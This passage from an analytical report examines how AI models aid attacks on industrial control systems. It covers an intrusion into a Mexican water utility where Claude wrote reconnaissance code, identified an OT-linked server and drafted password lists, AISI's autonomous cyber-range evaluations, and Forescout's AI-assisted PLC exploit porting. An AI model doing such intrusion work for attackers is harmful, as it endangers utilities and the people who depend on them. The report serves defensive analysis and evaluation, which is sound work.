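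Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) attributes the damage to knowledge of refrigeration engineering. This is hard to reconcile with Moyal's account, since attackers who understood the compressors well would have little need to send them so many configurations. But the article also infers the attackers' knowledge from the result, and the two explanations can be combined, since the attackers could have asked an AI model how refrigeration works and then used a plain script to make the changes.

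Stronger evidence would be a record of the attackers' exchanges with a model, or code with signs of machine authorship. Copia cites an example of such code from Poland, where the national computer emergency team analyzed malware used against manufacturing and energy facilities in December 2025. One function differed from the rest of the script in structure and style and had comments that a human developer would be unlikely to write. In Israel, the intruders destroyed forensic evidence, so investigators may never settle the question.

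The supermarket attacks in France needed AI even less, because a simple script could repeat the same settings change in every store.

AI might have helped earlier, in finding a way into the controllers. The security company Finite State gave an AI-driven workflow a vulnerable version of the Danfoss controllers' software without saying what flaws to look for. Within hours, the workflow found two of three flaws that researchers had already disclosed. Finite State confirmed one in the laboratory and the other by reading the code, but did not demonstrate a complete remote attack. According to Security Buzz, there is no evidence that the attackers in France used these flaws.

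### A water utility in Mexico

The most detailed public record of AI in an attack on an industrial target comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several government organizations, including a municipal water utility. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's material, and Dragos analyzed more than 350 items related to the utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Investigators could read the AI's output directly, which they could not do in the Israeli case.

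Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the data that came back. Claude wrote the 17,000-line, 49-module main program for exploring the network and kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that this reduced days or weeks of development to hours.

The intruder had shown no interest in OT and no real knowledge of it. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial systems, and identified the server as potentially valuable. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and prepared lists of likely passwords. Every login attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the industrial systems.

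Knowing that a server leads to the pumps helps an intruder choose a target, but the intruder would still need to learn how the pumps and tanks behave. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that a model able to recognize such a server supplies the knowledge whose scarcity has kept attacks on machinery rare. The intruder never got past the login page, so the case provides no evidence about the work that would have followed. Dragos wrote in May that current models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, though the models made those systems easier to notice from an office network.

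For a data center, the early stages still matter. An intruder who has stolen an office password may not know that the network also leads to a BMS. If the intruder learns this from a model within hours, defenders have less time to find the intruder before someone tries the connection.

### Frontier models on simulated industrial networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most relevant controlled tests. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets in attacking them without human help. One range imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology (OT).

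In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed Cooling Tower. The model got stuck on Cooling Tower's IT sections, so the failure provides little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

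AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The improvement took about a month.

AISI's test is solid evidence that a model can carry an attack from an office network into a simulated industrial one on its own. But AISI gave the model initial access to the network, which was small and had no active defenders. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would have triggered alerts. It got ten attempts, each from a fresh start, while a real intruder may not get a second attempt if the first sets off an alarm.

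The range's name could mislead data center owners. The Decoder describes the range's target as control technology of the kind found in power plants and factories. An owner couldn't tell from a high score whether a model could overheat a server hall with spare chillers and staff who can run the pumps by hand. Every attempt also used the same range, so owners can't use the score to estimate how much work a second, different plant would take.

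Models have become considerably more capable since May, so these scores are better read as a minimum. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The tests were not specific to industrial systems, but they suggest that models are improving faster at getting through weakly defended networks than at staying hidden in them.

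### Moving an exploit between two controllers

In an experiment published in September 2026, Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an exploit to another controller. Such adaptation is part of the work that Dragos expected to make TRITON hard to reuse. The researchers gave Claude a working exploit for one PLC, the firmware of a similar model from the same manufacturer, and a physical PLC to test on.

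The exploit worked, but a researcher had to correct false leads and direct Claude to the relevant part of the firmware. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of sessions over several days and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Once the exploit ran, Claude produced two working variations in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for something more ambitious, and one of the test programs permanently ruined the PLC.

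Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show how much time the model saved, if any. It used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Still, the experiment shows that AI can help with device transfer even when the software is closed and specific to one product, at a price almost any attacker could afford.

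A PLC ruined in a laboratory only has to be replaced, but ruining one during an attack on a live site would alert the staff and perhaps end the operation. Attackers who use AI therefore still need equipment to practice on.

### What AI shortens and what it leaves

AI probably saves the most work in writing code that communicates with a controller. A model might have caught the errors that Dragos had to correct in Pipedream. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had worse errors. According to Help Net Security, the security company Darktrace found that a mistake in the malware's targeting check made it delete itself, and that its support for industrial protocols was unfinished. A good coding model could plausibly have fixed both faults, but the developers would still have needed to know what the controllers' values meant in the plants they wanted to attack.

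Models can also read manuals quickly, as the Mexican case showed. A controller may list hundreds of values, and a model can find in seconds the few that concern pump speed. This helps most with factory-programmed machines, because their manuals describe what each value does.

Attackers are likely to use AI next to interpret stolen project files. PLC programs are code, so a capable model should be able to explain much of one and suggest which parts protect the equipment. None of the attacks or tests described here measured this, so how much engineering work it would save is a guess. A model also can't recover what the file leaves out, such as whether the standby pump is out for repair or whether technicians routinely override a certain alarm.

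Access depends partly on how well defenders secure their systems. AI can find weaknesses and try passwords faster, but the intruder still failed to get past the Mexican utility's login page. A better model doesn't give an attacker a path to a controller that has no outside network connection, although it may find a forgotten connection sooner.

Physical feedback is the hardest part to speed up. A model can send new settings to a cooling plant every second, but the water takes minutes to warm. A simulation would be faster, and AI could help build one, but somebody would have to check it against measurements from the real plant.

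The earlier formula for attacking several halls, effort = F + V × c, shows how much the remaining work matters. Suppose, using the same invented values, that the shared work takes 10 units and each design takes 5, of which 2 go to reading programs and documents and 3 to learning about the building and testing. If AI cuts the shared work to 2 units and the reading to half a unit per design, the effort for twenty identical halls falls from 15 units to 5.5, or by 63 percent. For twenty different halls, it falls from 110 to 72, or by 35 percent. Even if AI eliminated all the coding and reading, the twenty different halls would still take 60 units.

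*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicted that machine learning would help advanced attackers model an industrial process and fail less often, but would not improve the operations of less sophisticated ones. The Mexican intruder is a counterexample for the early stages of an attack, because AI gave someone with little knowledge of OT a useful lead. The prediction may hold up better for the later stages, where a skilled team can recognize an AI model's mistakes before they reach the equipment.

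### AI for defenders

Owners can use the same abilities, and they start with more information. They have the original project files with the engineers' comments, current drawings, and staff who know which pump is out for repair. They can also test a change on a spare controller without having to avoid detection.

Finite State's experiment is the most direct evidence that AI can help. Its workflow found flaws in a refrigeration controller within hours, so a manufacturer could use it before shipping a product, and a buyer could use it before purchase. But it missed one of the three known flaws, so a clean result wouldn't prove that a controller is safe.

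Reviewing control programs is a promising use of AI, but less evidence supports it. The August advisory tells owners to check for changes in their PLC programs, and ordinary comparison software can find every difference from a trusted copy without AI. Judging which differences matter is harder, as with the altered program the FBI found. A model could explain each change in plain language and flag those that affect alarms or shutdowns. An engineer who knows the site's hazards should decide, since Forescout warns that defenders will encounter the same false leads and unsafe assumptions as its own researchers did.

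Putting a project file on an outside AI service also creates another copy for someone to steal. Help Net Security reports that Kaspersky, a security company, expects the industrial knowledge that firms enter into public AI models to help attackers eventually. An operator can reduce the risk by running a model on its own computers or by getting the service to agree to strict limits on what it keeps.

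The speed of automated attacks is the other difficulty. Forescout advises companies to decide in advance which defensive actions software may take without waiting for a person, and how to reverse them. In a data center, blocking an unknown computer from the controllers' network is fairly safe. Disconnecting the BMS is riskier because some cooling equipment may depend on it for set points. Fast, automated attacks can be easier to notice, though. The warning signs listed in the August advisory include connections that look scripted and activity outside working hours, and an intruder who tries hundreds of settings in one night would produce both.
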